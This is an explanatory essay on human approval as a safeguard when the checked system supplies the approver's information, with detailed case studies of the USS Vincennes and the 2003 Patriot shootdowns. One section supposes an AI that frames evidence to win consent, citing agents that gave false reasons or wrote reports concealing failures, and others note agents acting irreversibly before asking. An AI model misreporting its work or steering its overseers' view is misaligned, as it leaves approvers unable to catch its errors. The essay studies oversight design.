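# Human approval of AI decisions when the AI supplies the information

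## What a human approver decides, and what the approver depends on

Human approval is a safeguard that lets a machine or an AI system propose an action but requires a person's consent before the action takes effect. Armies use it for firing missiles, and hospitals use it for diagnoses. Software companies use it for AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer and pause now and then for permission. Several governments have promised it for launching nuclear weapons. In many of these settings, the person who consents knows about the case mainly through the system that proposed the action. Critics of approval rules argue that this weakens the safeguard, perhaps badly.

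The crew of an American Patriot battery, a ground unit that shoots down missiles and aircraft, faced such a decision in March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war. Their radar display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, heading directly at them. The battery sent a radio query that a friendly aircraft should have answered with a code, but it received no answer. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). They fired and hit a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both men aboard.

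A *reserved decision* is one that a rule leaves to a human. For a missile battery, that is usually whether to fire. The *approver* is the human whose consent the machine's proposal needs. The *checked system* is the machine or AI whose proposal the approver judges, here the Patriot's radar and computer. The *situation picture* is everything the approver sees about the state of the world at that moment. *Framing* is the choice of what the approver sees, how it is labeled and ordered, which options are offered, and what the deadline is. Someone always makes that choice, though it may have been a programmer ten years earlier.

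In air defence the picture consists largely of tracks. A *track* is a moving object as the computer records and displays it, with a number and a label such as friend, unknown or hostile. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) explains that an operator or the software assigns the label from the object's position, speed and electronic emissions. The label also depends on the object's response to *IFF* (identification friend or foe), a radio query that a transponder on the aircraft answers with a code. An enemy aircraft gives no valid answer, but neither does a friendly one with a failed transponder. The screen shows the label, which is a conclusion, next to measurements such as speed and height.

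### The links before the decision

The approver's yes or no is the last in a series of steps. The table shows these steps for an air defence battery and for an invented office case in which an AI agent asks permission to delete a folder.

| Link | Air defence battery | AI agent and a folder |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Radar echoes, IFF replies | The files and logs the agent opened |
| Selection | Which echoes reach the screen | Which files the agent mentions |
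| Labelling | "Hostile" | "Unused" |
| Summary | One symbol with speed and height | "412 old backups" |
| Recommendation | Engage | Delete |
| Explanation | Flight path fits a known missile type | "Copies exist elsewhere" |
| Deadline | About a minute | Before tonight's update |
| Decision | Fire or hold | Approve or refuse |

Real systems merge some of these links and skip others. This way of dividing the work comes from human factors research. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work that can be automated into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, so we can know that a human selects the action without knowing how far the other three functions are automated.

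The AI's selection of information is easy to overlook because an approver cannot see what was left out. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, apply the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's finding that people tend to treat the information in front of them as all there is. A reviewer who is given a list of proposed targets has to look for reasons against each one, and the deadline limits how much they can look. Amoroso and colleagues cite press reports from Gaza in which an anonymous source said human review of an AI-marked target took about 20 seconds. They also doubt the common hope that faster detection by AI early-warning systems will give leaders more time in the half hour or less between nuclear launch and impact. Someone has to verify the AI's output, which may use up the time saved.

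Rules that reserve a decision for humans usually cover only the final step, not the earlier steps that supply the information. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi made a non-binding agreement that AI must not replace human judgment in authorizing or executing a nuclear launch. Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, welcomes the agreement in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, but also draws attention to the intelligence, surveillance and decision-support systems that shape what leaders believe. Leaders may not know that AI helped shape those beliefs. Shanahan also records an exception. In a 2022 United Nations working paper, France, Britain and the United States promised human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, and "informing" covers the earlier steps. A human "in the loop" in nuclear policy has also historically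 meant someone who verifies and analyses the information, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*.

A requirement for human control can guarantee very little. Hawley reports in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that American air defence systems have had to operate under "positive human control" for decades, although nobody has clearly defined the requirement. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, found that developers and users believed they had met it with little more than "a warm body" at the controls. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a reviewer needs usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, the authority to intervene and a practical way to change the outcome. A rule that gives a human the final decision provides the authority and perhaps the practical way, but not the evidence or the time.

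The system's design also determines what happens when the approver does nothing. Engineers often use a scale of automation by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank. In the revised version on PetroWiki, an encyclopedia of petroleum engineering, the computer acts at one level if the human approves, and at the next level unless the human disapproves. Patriot fires in semi-automatic mode only if an operator authorizes it, and in automatic mode unless an operator stops it. If the operator does nothing because they are unsure or looking at another screen, the system therefore holds fire in the first mode and fires in the second. Some AI agents ask for approval after they have already done something irreversible. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), the human has then only been notified and has no control over the action.

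### The argument in four steps

The case against relying on approval runs as follows.

1. Approval protects only if the approver can tell good proposals from bad ones.
2. Telling them apart requires information.
3. The checked system supplies that information.
4. So an error or bias in the system can reach both the proposal and the evidence for it.

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition, because an approver who consents to everything stops nothing, and one who refuses everything stops the good proposals along with the bad. A small exception is that a pause can help by itself. The Ministry of Defence thought that the Patriot computer would probably have relabelled the Tornado if the crew had waited. In practice, approvers have a poor record of telling good proposals from bad. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviewed the research and found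 that the vast majority of it suggests people cannot oversee algorithms reliably.

Few people would dispute premise 2 in the abstract. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes it in an account of oversight in which a person can intervene only if they understand enough to recognize that something is wrong. It is harder to know which information the approver needs. A user who approves an agent's general plan cannot catch a wrong setting in one of its commands. Inspecting the command does not always help either. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the action itself may not contain what the approver needs to know, since a harmless step can complete a harmful sequence.

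Premise 3 is empirical, and whether it is true depends on the installation. A radiologist who gets an AI warning of bleeding in the brain can open the scan and look. Beyond their own equipment, the Patriot crew had little more than a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that a human in the loop is a meaningful solution only if that human can see into the loop independently. *Independent evidence* here means information about the case that does not pass through the system being checked.

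The other three steps establish only that step 4 is possible. How often one fault corrupts both the proposal and the evidence is again an empirical question, and the answer depends on where the fault occurs. If only the label is wrong, the speed and height on the screen can still be correct, and an attentive operator may notice that they do not fit the label. If the sensor is wrong, the label and the displayed data can all be wrong and still agree with each other.

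People who quote the argument often slide between two conclusions. The strong conclusion, that approval is worthless, follows only if premise 3 holds completely, and it seldom does. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a computer warning of incoming American missiles and decided that it was probably false. According to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), he did so partly because he knew the warning system was new and relatively untested. He had not learned that from the display. One such case refutes the strong conclusion as a general claim, but it doesn't show how often an approver will have such knowledge or act on it.

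The weak conclusion is that approval catches fewer errors than it appears to. It has good support, partly because approval can seem to improve without becoming more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three user studies in which people verified the work of AI agents. With an existing display of the agent's steps, participants missed small errors with large effects. With a new display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. An organisation that judged the new display by its users' confidence would have overrated it. Even if only the weak conclusion is true, policy can suffer, because officials who count on a human to catch an algorithm's mistakes may adopt an algorithm they would otherwise have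 refused.

An approver can accept a wrong proposal because they ignored other evidence or because they had none, and the literature tends not to separate these two reasons. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it against other available evidence. Kahn and colleagues divide its results into errors of omission, when a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, when a person follows a wrong instruction. *Over-reliance* means accepting the machine's output when it is wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires that overseers remain aware of a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", as quoted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). This awareness may help a person who ignores other evidence, but a person who has none can be alert and free of automation bias and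 still approve a wrong proposal.

### Where a bad frame comes from

The simplest source of false information is unintentional error by the machine. The Soviet warning system, for example, mistook sunlight on clouds for missiles and reported them. Independent evidence is the natural remedy, because a second source has no particular reason to contain the same mistake.

A poorly designed system may mislead the approver even when it has the right data. Kahn and colleagues describe Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice produced inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot shut off, and the flight management system issued so many warnings that the crew could hardly recognize what was happening, even though one of the warnings was that the aircraft had stalled. A similar problem arose in 1988, when the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner while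 the ship's computer correctly showed the airliner climbing. Both crews needed a display they could read under stress, and practice with it; more data would have done little to help them.

The third possibility is a system with aims of its own, which chooses what to show the approver in order to win consent. This could happen without malice or much understanding if training had rewarded approval more than accuracy. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which AI agents gave reasons that had not driven their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. This behavior does not establish that the agents had aims, since a badly trained system might produce it by error. The distinction matters because accidental errors occur regardless of where the approver looks, while a system that works for approval would tend to leave its errors where the approver does not check. The approver could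 then catch many errors over a long period and still know little about the ones that got through.

### Why the usual models do not transfer easily

People who defend reserved decisions often have a pilot or a missile crew in mind. *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations, makes the pilot in command "the final authority" over the operation of the aircraft. The rule makes sense for someone who can look out of the window, compare instruments and talk to a controller. But modern pilots increasingly rely on the aircraft's own interpretation of outside conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 Max to help prevent stalls. Pilots could override it, but Boeing had not properly told them about it. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. The pilots on both flights had final authority but did not understand what the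 aircraft was doing.

A person can have final authority without a hand on the controls. US Navy pilots keep their hands off the stick while a catapult launches an F/A-18 from a carrier, because the flight computer sets the angle more safely than they can. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, uses this example to argue against the assumption that more human control is always safer. The point is fair and compatible with the weak conclusion. Where the computer is reliably better and the pilot has no time to judge, requiring the pilot's consent would add delay and perhaps new mistakes.

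The two-person rule for nuclear weapons is meant to keep a lone individual from performing an incorrect or unauthorized act. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) requires that each member of the team be able to detect such an act promptly, so being present is not enough. For missile crews, the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) adds that both members must authenticate an execution order before they start a launch command. They compare a code in the order with one from a sealed envelope, kept in a safe that neither can open alone. The envelope is independent evidence because whoever sends the order cannot alter what is already in the safe. But it shows only whether the order is genuine. If a false warning had led a president to give a genuine order, the codes would match, and both officers would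 confirm the match.

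## The USS Vincennes: accurate data, wrong picture

Captain Will Rogers of the American cruiser USS Vincennes had far more information than a missile officer comparing codes. His ship carried Aegis, a system of radar, computers and missiles that could track several hundred aircraft at once. On 3 July 1988, near the Strait of Hormuz, Aegis tracked Iran Air Flight 655 accurately from takeoff until two of the ship's missiles hit it, killing all 290 people aboard. Rogers himself had made the decision reserved for a human, to fire, because he believed the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending to attack.

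Most of the evidence comes from the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the report of an inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty. His team could compare the crew's testimony with magnetic tapes on which the ship's computers had stored the radar data and many of the operators' button presses. The tapes do not include the console actions of Rogers and his two senior advisers, so nobody can tell from them what those three officers called up on their screens.

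Iran and Iraq were at war, and the US Navy was escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf. That morning Iranian gunboats had fired on the Vincennes's helicopter. In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history command, writes that the shots were probably a warning and that Rogers chased the boats into Iranian waters against standing orders. Rogers was still fighting them when the airliner took off. One of the ship's two guns jammed, and when the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, books and loose equipment flew around the control room. Rogers thought the boats were the more urgent threat and kept his own screen on them.

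### From detection to firing

The table combines the tapes with the crew's actions. Times are Greenwich Mean Time and distances are in nautical miles.

| Time | Distance | Recorded altitude | On the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 ft | Radar detects the aircraft over the runway at Bandar Abbas |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 ft | An operator reports a military IFF reply and a possible F-14 |
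| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 ft | The captain's adviser tells headquarters that an F-14 is approaching |
| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 ft | Rogers decides not to fire yet |
| 06:53 | 16 to 14 | 11,230 to 12,000 ft | Reports of a descent reach the captain late in this minute |
| 06:54 | 12 | 12,370 ft | Rogers turns the firing key, five seconds into the minute |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 ft | The first missile hits |

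About seven minutes passed between detection of the aircraft and the decision to fire. According to General George Crist, Rogers knew of the aircraft for roughly the last four minutes and had less than a minute to make his final decision. Crist headed Central Command, to which Fogarty reported, and wrote the first of two endorsements printed with the Department of Defense report.

Rogers's deadline depended on what he thought the aircraft was. His defensive missiles became less effective inside ten miles, and Iranian fighters could carry Maverick missiles with a range of up to 13 miles. If he had believed the aircraft was an airliner climbing to its cruising height, he would have had no such deadline at the same distances. The wrong label therefore also left Rogers less time to discover the mistake.

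### How the airliner became an F-14

The airliner's first label came from a standing order that required American ships to identify every track from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", whatever the aircraft was doing. An operator applied the label as the airliner reached the sea. Crist later moved to correct the order.

The second label came from an IFF reply. Civilian and military aircraft both answer IFF queries in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Flight 655 replied in Mode III throughout, using the code its control tower had assigned, and the ship's main computer never recorded any other kind of reply from it. But about three minutes after takeoff, the identification supervisor saw a Mode II reply on a separate indicator. American intelligence associated the reply's code, 1100, with Iranian F-14s.

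Fogarty thought the reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, which was both a civilian airport and an air base. The indicator displayed replies only from a chosen band of distances, called the range gate. The supervisor selected the airliner as it left the runway, which placed the gate around the airfield, and he kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner's symbol moved towards the ship on his screen, but the gate stayed around the airfield because an operator had to move it by hand. That day a layer of air over the sea was also carrying radio signals well beyond their usual range. A parked aircraft could therefore reply to the ship's query, and the indicator would show that reply while the supervisor had the airliner selected. Crist found this plausible but said that nobody could verify the source.

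On this account, the reply was real and the indicator showed it correctly, but the operator matched it to the wrong aircraft. The mistake is understandable, since selecting an aircraft looks like asking about that aircraft. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look for a way to make the gate follow the selected track.

The supervisor announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit, and many of the crew remembered hearing it. Another operator typed the label onto the large screen, which then showed one man's inference from a single radio reply alongside the course and speed from the radar. The captain's air-defence adviser passed the label to headquarters, and the ship's warnings on the military distress frequency changed from "unidentified Iranian aircraft" to "Iranian fighter" and then to "Iranian F-14". Crist wrote that the aircraft had a "positive, authoritative identification"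 once the crew had entered it in the computer as an F-14.

Some of the crew looked for other evidence. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who kept the air picture up to date, said he repeated the IFF query and got only Mode III. The identification supervisor looked at the airline schedule, but Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late. Cox adds that the dark room and a difference in time zones made the schedule harder to use. One officer stood up and told Rogers the contact might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard.

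None of this led the crew to drop the F-14 label, because an F-14 might do nearly everything an airliner would do. Iranian military aircraft also sent Mode III and sometimes followed civilian air routes, and an F-14 could fly with its radar off. The aircraft's silence was also poor evidence, because the airliner's pilot was busy with air traffic control and probably not listening to the civilian distress frequency, and according to the task force's own briefing, commercial aircraft would not answer on the military one. In the second endorsement, Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the ship's sensors had given no clear indication that the contact was not an F-14. Radar operators could not judge its size. Altitude was more informative, and Fogarty called it one of the most useful indicators that an aircraft had no hostile intent.

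Requiring a second approver also failed as a safeguard. At 06:51 the Vincennes asked the task force commander to approve engaging the aircraft at 20 miles unless it turned away. He agreed, and told the ship to warn the aircraft first. He based his consent on the captain's label for the aircraft. According to the Department of Defense report, he had no usable real-time data link and could not have checked what the ship told him.

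### What the captain could see

Rogers's main view of the air battle was a row of four large screens, each 42 inches square. They showed symbols on a flat map with lines for course and speed, and operators could add a label of up to 24 characters. The screens could not show altitude in real time, so an officer had to select the aircraft and read its altitude from a smaller character display on a console. Rogers did not usually use his own character display because he preferred to rely on operators who, he said, were better trained to read it.

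Rogers therefore relied heavily on the air-defence adviser at his left, his most trusted air-defence officer, whom he had moved there for operations in the Gulf. The adviser also had to talk to headquarters by radio, and Fogarty concluded that the combined duties had reduced his ability to assess the aircraft independently. The officer who now held the ship's own air-defence post had not completed his formal qualification for it. In the final minute he repeatedly pressed the button to engage and got a prompt to select a weapon. Crist thought the reorganisation was tactically sound but had in effect removed a double check.

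In the last minute and forty seconds, by Crist's account, the adviser told Rogers as a fact that the aircraft had left its flight path and was descending fast towards the ship. The adviser was repeating what the tactical information coordinator and others had told him. If he had looked at the console in front of him, he would have seen the altitude rising. He told the inquiry, "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He had worked with these people and thought them reliable.

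His attitude had some justification. Crowe argued in his endorsement, also in the Department of Defense report, that nobody can double-check every piece of data in combat and that senior officers must rely on their teams. But he also wanted someone to confirm a report that changes the situation just as the captain is about to fire. The report that the aircraft was descending was of this kind, and someone could have checked it by looking at one number.

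### Three explanations of the false descent

The airliner did not descend before the missiles hit it. Fogarty found that the altitudes passed to Rogers were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, at 06:53:45. The first report of a descent then came 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire. Several operators remembered a descent, and neither Fogarty nor the two endorsers fully reconciled those memories with the tapes.

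The inquiry's best-known explanation is that the crew expected an attack. After the formal hearing had closed, a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist whom Fogarty had asked for advice suggested that the coordinator, convinced that he was watching an F-14, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit an attack. The term for this was "scenario fulfillment". The crew did have reasons to expect an attack. The Navy had warned of one over the 4 July weekend, and an F-14 had flown a patrol from Bandar Abbas on each of the previous eight days. But the same airport also had ten civilian flights scheduled for 3 July.

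Expectation explains why the error made the aircraft look more dangerous and why so few people questioned it. It is a weak explanation of the error itself, because it doesn't identify where the false number came from and would fit almost any mistake in the expected direction. Crowe noted that three other people on watch had supported the coordinator's belief but might not have reached it independently.

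Fogarty made the more mundane suggestion that the coordinator had mixed up range and altitude, or had called out ranges that others took for altitudes. This closely fits the coordinator's reports, which Crist described as a descent of 1,000 feet per mile. If a listener took ranges of 11, 10 and then 9 miles for thousands of feet, the aircraft would seem to descend at exactly that rate. The coordinator remembered the aircraft being at 10 miles and 10,000 feet when the ship launched its missiles, but the tapes show it at 10 miles and 12,950 feet. The match between his two figures hints at a mix-up, though people remember round numbers easily.

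Rogers offered a third explanation. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, examined it in detail. The Vincennes first gave the airliner track number 4474. A nearby frigate, USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft and reported it over the shared data link as 4131. Aegis identified the two tracks as one aircraft, kept 4131, and released 4474 for reuse without alerting the operators. Another ship then gave 4474 to an American attack aircraft more than 100 miles away, over the Gulf of Oman. According to Rogers, he asked what 4474 was doing, and an operator typed in the number instead of selecting the symbol on the screen. The answer correctly described the American aircraft, which was fast and descending.

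Dotterway supports this account partly by correlating the altitudes and distances on the tapes. With every record included, the correlation was weak, at −0.293. Without the single record of the reused 4474, it was −0.997, close to a straight line. This confirms that the 4474 record belonged to a different aircraft, but Fogarty's timeline had already identified it as a friendly strike aircraft far to the southeast. The correlation is weaker support than it seems because it does not show whether anyone passed that aircraft's altitude to Rogers.

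The speeds are better evidence. Operators remembered the contact at 445 and 450 knots, and the ship's report after the shootdown gave 445. The tapes never show the airliner above about 385 knots before the missiles hit. When an operator on the Vincennes selected the reused track number 4474 for five seconds at 06:52, the recorded speed was 448 knots. Confusing range with altitude would not explain the speeds the operators remembered.

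The timing poses a problem for Rogers's account. Track 4474 dropped out of the ship's system forty seconds after the five-second selection, apparently before the reports of a descent that Fogarty accepted. However, some operators remembered the descent starting earlier, when the aircraft was still 20 to 25 miles away and 4474 was still available. Fogarty rejected a track mix-up, reasoning that no two tracks had carried the number 4131. That does not address Rogers's account, which depends on the reuse of 4474.

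Cox presents the hypothesis as fact, while Dotterway and her thesis adviser Nancy Roberts, in *The Vincennes Incident* (1995), present it as one possible explanation. The inquiry never identified the operator who supposedly typed the number, and Dotterway relied on interviews with Rogers, who had an obvious interest in the answer. The explanations do not exclude one another.

The range mix-up best fits the altitudes the coordinator reported, and the reused track number fits the speeds. Expectation helps explain why the adviser never looked down at his console.

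### The altitude indicator that RCA left out

An arrow beside the aircraft's symbol, showing whether it was climbing or descending, might have exposed the error whichever explanation is right. It would have contradicted a misheard range and stayed with the symbol when the track number changed. An engineer had asked for something like it more than a decade earlier.

Matt Jaffe worked in the mid-1970s for RCA, the company that built Aegis, and had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of the system. He wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. *Machine Failing* (2024), a Texas National Security Review study of software and military accidents, reports from an interview with Jaffe that he ended up screaming at his boss about it. Without this rate on the display, operators had to compare altitudes from different moments in their heads, on paper or with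 a calculator.

Jaffe's managers had reasons to refuse, and he conceded that some were valid. Space on the display was limited, more information might overload the operators, and the width of the radar beam could make the calculated rate unreliable. They also said the Navy had never asked for the indicator. Jaffe thought this was the root of the problem, because the Navy officers who advised RCA had not operated such systems. RCA sent them a written specification, and they came back for one meeting of a few hours.

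*Machine Failing* uses this history to argue that the causes of military software accidents often lie in development, years before anyone makes a combat decision. Developers set the requirements first and don't hear from operators until major changes are too expensive. The study finds a similar pattern in the Patriot shootdowns and in a 2017 collision that killed ten sailors on the destroyer USS John S. McCain. For contrast, it describes planning software used in the 2021 Kabul airlift, which developers had worked on in shorter cycles with its users.

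Jaffe gave his interview in 2023, long after the shootdown had made his request look prescient. The study also draws on a report by the General Accounting Office, the congressional audit agency, which is less open to hindsight because its staff finished their interviews before the shootdown. The staff found that crews in Aegis tests could often work out the direction and timing of the next simulated threat. Such tests are poor evidence of how a crew will read the display when an unexpected aircraft appears during a gun battle. Still, better software would not have made the adviser consult a number that his console already displayed.

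### What USS Sides knew

USS Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and had its own radar and IFF equipment. Its captain, David Carlson, aimed a missile radar at the aircraft, which a fighter pilot would probably have noticed and reacted to. The aircraft kept climbing and sent out no radar signals. Carlson judged it to be an airliner, according to Cox, but did not tell the Vincennes. He assumed the more advanced ship had a better picture.

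In 1988 Carlson testified that he had judged the aircraft a "non-threat" and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane, according to the Department of Defense report. He used the same term in an article quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*. A captain can decide that an aircraft is no threat to his ship without deciding that it is civilian. Two of Carlson's operators did recognise the airliner as a regular commercial flight. They said they told the officer in charge of the control room, who did not remember hearing it. Carlson learned of their identification only after the shootdown, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*.

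Independent evidence was available to Rogers from a ship that had just come under his tactical command. It did not reach him, partly because a message was lost in a noisy room and partly because Carlson deferred to the reputation of Aegis. Carlson's deference is more worrying for anyone who hopes to protect an approver with a second source, because the people who run that source may keep quiet when they disagree with a system they believe is better.

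### Whether the errors changed the decision

The false picture persisted after the engagement. According to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, Crowe told the public soon after the shootdown that Aegis had tracked the aircraft at 7,500 feet and descending. His account resembled the crew's reports and contradicted the tapes. When Crowe reviewed Fogarty's findings in August, he accepted that Aegis had collected accurate data, but he did not think the crew's errors had decided the outcome.

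Crowe argued in the Department of Defense report that Rogers would have faced much the same situation without the errors. Even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile". It had left a military airfield during a battle, was heading straight for the ship and did not answer. Even at its true altitude of more than 13,000 feet, Crowe wrote, it could have attacked within the next nine miles. He thought it unlikely that the altitude report had been decisive.

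Crist disagreed about the altitude. He wrote that many factors had played a part, but that the adviser's last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Still, he and Crowe both accepted that Rogers had acted reasonably on what he knew, and Crowe recommended against even the mild administrative censure that Crist had given another officer.

The sequence of events gives each of them some support. Rogers had asked for permission to fire before the descent reports that Fogarty accepted, which supports Crowe's view. But at 20 miles he held fire, despite a recommendation to engage, because the aircraft was not emitting the radar signals he expected from an F-14. By the time he fired, the aircraft was closer and still had not answered, and his adviser had told him it was diving. The shorter distance alone might have been enough to make him fire. Fogarty was inclined to disagree with Crowe,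 and wrote that Rogers might not have fired if the ship's computer had been his only source of tactical information.

If Crowe was right, a careful captain with an accurate picture would have killed the same 290 people, because the aircraft counted as hostile under the rules until someone proved otherwise, and he had under a minute to find proof. The case would then count more heavily against human approval than the usual version of the story does, since better information helps an approver only if it could change the decision. Crowe still recommended that the Navy examine ways to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen and do more work on how the displays support rapid decisions.

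The adviser trusted his colleagues over the machine, even though the machine had the correct altitude. People who cite the Vincennes as mainly a case of blind trust in a machine are therefore wrong. Aegis supplied good measurements and people turned them into a false report, so the case gives little direct support to the third premise of the argument against approval, that the system being checked supplies the approver's evidence. The system's design did contribute to the error, through the fixed range gate, the missing altitude on the large screen and perhaps the unannounced change of track number.

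Rogers had the authority to refuse and accurate data a few feet away, but he relied on what his adviser told him, so neither protected the airliner. Software that condenses sensor data into a sentence for a commander would take the adviser's place, and the commander would depend on it in the same way. American ships in the Gulf had challenged 150 aircraft in the month before the shootdown, only two of them airliners, but a single disaster is not enough to estimate how often commanders are misinformed in this way.

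## The Patriot shootdowns: a machine's label and a one-minute deadline

In the two fatal Patriot shootdowns of 2003, unlike on the Vincennes, the false report came from the machine.

Patriot's main task in the Iraq war was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, notes that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, though a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. In March, Patriot labelled the British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Eleven days later it displayed a ballistic missile near Karbala, but the only target there was a US Navy F/A-18. Each label gave the soldiers grounds to fire and a reason to do so quickly.

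### Tornado ZG710

The Tornado, serial number ZG710, was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait shortly before three in the morning, local time. It was following the published speeds and heights for the approach and had just begun to descend. The Patriot computer classified hostile missiles by their flight path and other features, and the descending Tornado met its criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available around the world, and the inquiry summarised by the Ministry of Defence found them far too broad for a war against Iraq.

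A missing IFF reply was one of those criteria, so the computer had used it in choosing the label. When the crew queried the track and got no reply, they may have felt that this confirmed the label on the screen, although it was not independent evidence.

The aircraft did not respond because its IFF had a fault, most likely in the power supply. Some power failures set off no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had checked the IFF's encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The air force had a procedure for returning without working IFF, but the airmen could use it only if they knew theirs had failed.

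Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code called Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The inquiry thought this made the accident more likely. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), a master's thesis at MIT, describes Mode 1 as a double-check that the crew lacked. But Mode 1 might not have helped, because a power failure that disabled the whole transponder would have disabled Mode 1 too.

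Other radars would have provided a better check, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only the voice relay to battalion headquarters. McCarthy argues that nobody could have identified a track over that relay in the time available. Headquarters could, however, have used it days earlier to tell the crew to narrow the missile criteria, and the crew could have entered the new values by hand.

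Sources differ on how long the decision allowed. The Ministry of Defence gives one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's human factors work on the system, gives less than ten seconds. Neither source specifies when the period begins, so the two figures may measure different intervals.

Even within a minute, the crew had one useful option, which was to wait. The computer would probably have relabelled the Tornado as its flight path changed. This complicates the argument against approval, because the correction would have come from the system being checked, without an outside source. But the crew could not have known that the label was about to change, and if the label had been right, waiting could have killed them. Their training had also taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not concentrated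 on recognising false alarms.

Perhaps what the crew most needed to know was that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, which no display would have shown them. Operational tests had already revealed the problem, but according to *Machine Failing*, nobody had corrected it or included it in operator training. A crew who knew of it would have had a specific reason to watch a descending track for a few more seconds, much as Petrov had a reason to doubt a new warning system.

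The American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired within the rules and in "perceived self-defense." It attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed the transponder's failure as one of eight contributing factors, most of which were in place before the crew saw the symbol.

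### The Navy F/A-18 and the second look

Two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and fired at it. Nobody was hurt, but coalition pilots had reason to fear their own side's air defences. Lieutenant Nathan White, who flew F/A-18s from the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, wrote in his last e-mail home that avoiding Patriots was one of his top concerns, according to UPI (2003).

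By then, commanders had added a human step. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars*, they wanted a "second look" before any launch, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The control system stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody switched a launcher back to ready.

On 2 April White was flying back from a mission over Baghdad when Patriot reported a ballistic missile. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* adds that Patriot radars could produce such "ghost tracks" when they stood close together and followed the same aircraft. The tactical director, who oversaw several batteries from the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare the launchers, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. Near the end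 of its flight, the interceptor switched on its own seeker to find the missile. There was no missile, and the seeker found White's aircraft instead, and he was killed.

The standby order failed partly because it added a step without giving the director a new source of information or more time. It also tied the second check to a switch that people normally use to ready the launchers. In semi-automatic mode, firing would still have required a separate decision, but in automatic mode, readying the launchers also authorised them to fire. A person who was not thinking about the mode could therefore authorise a launch while believing that the decision was still to come.

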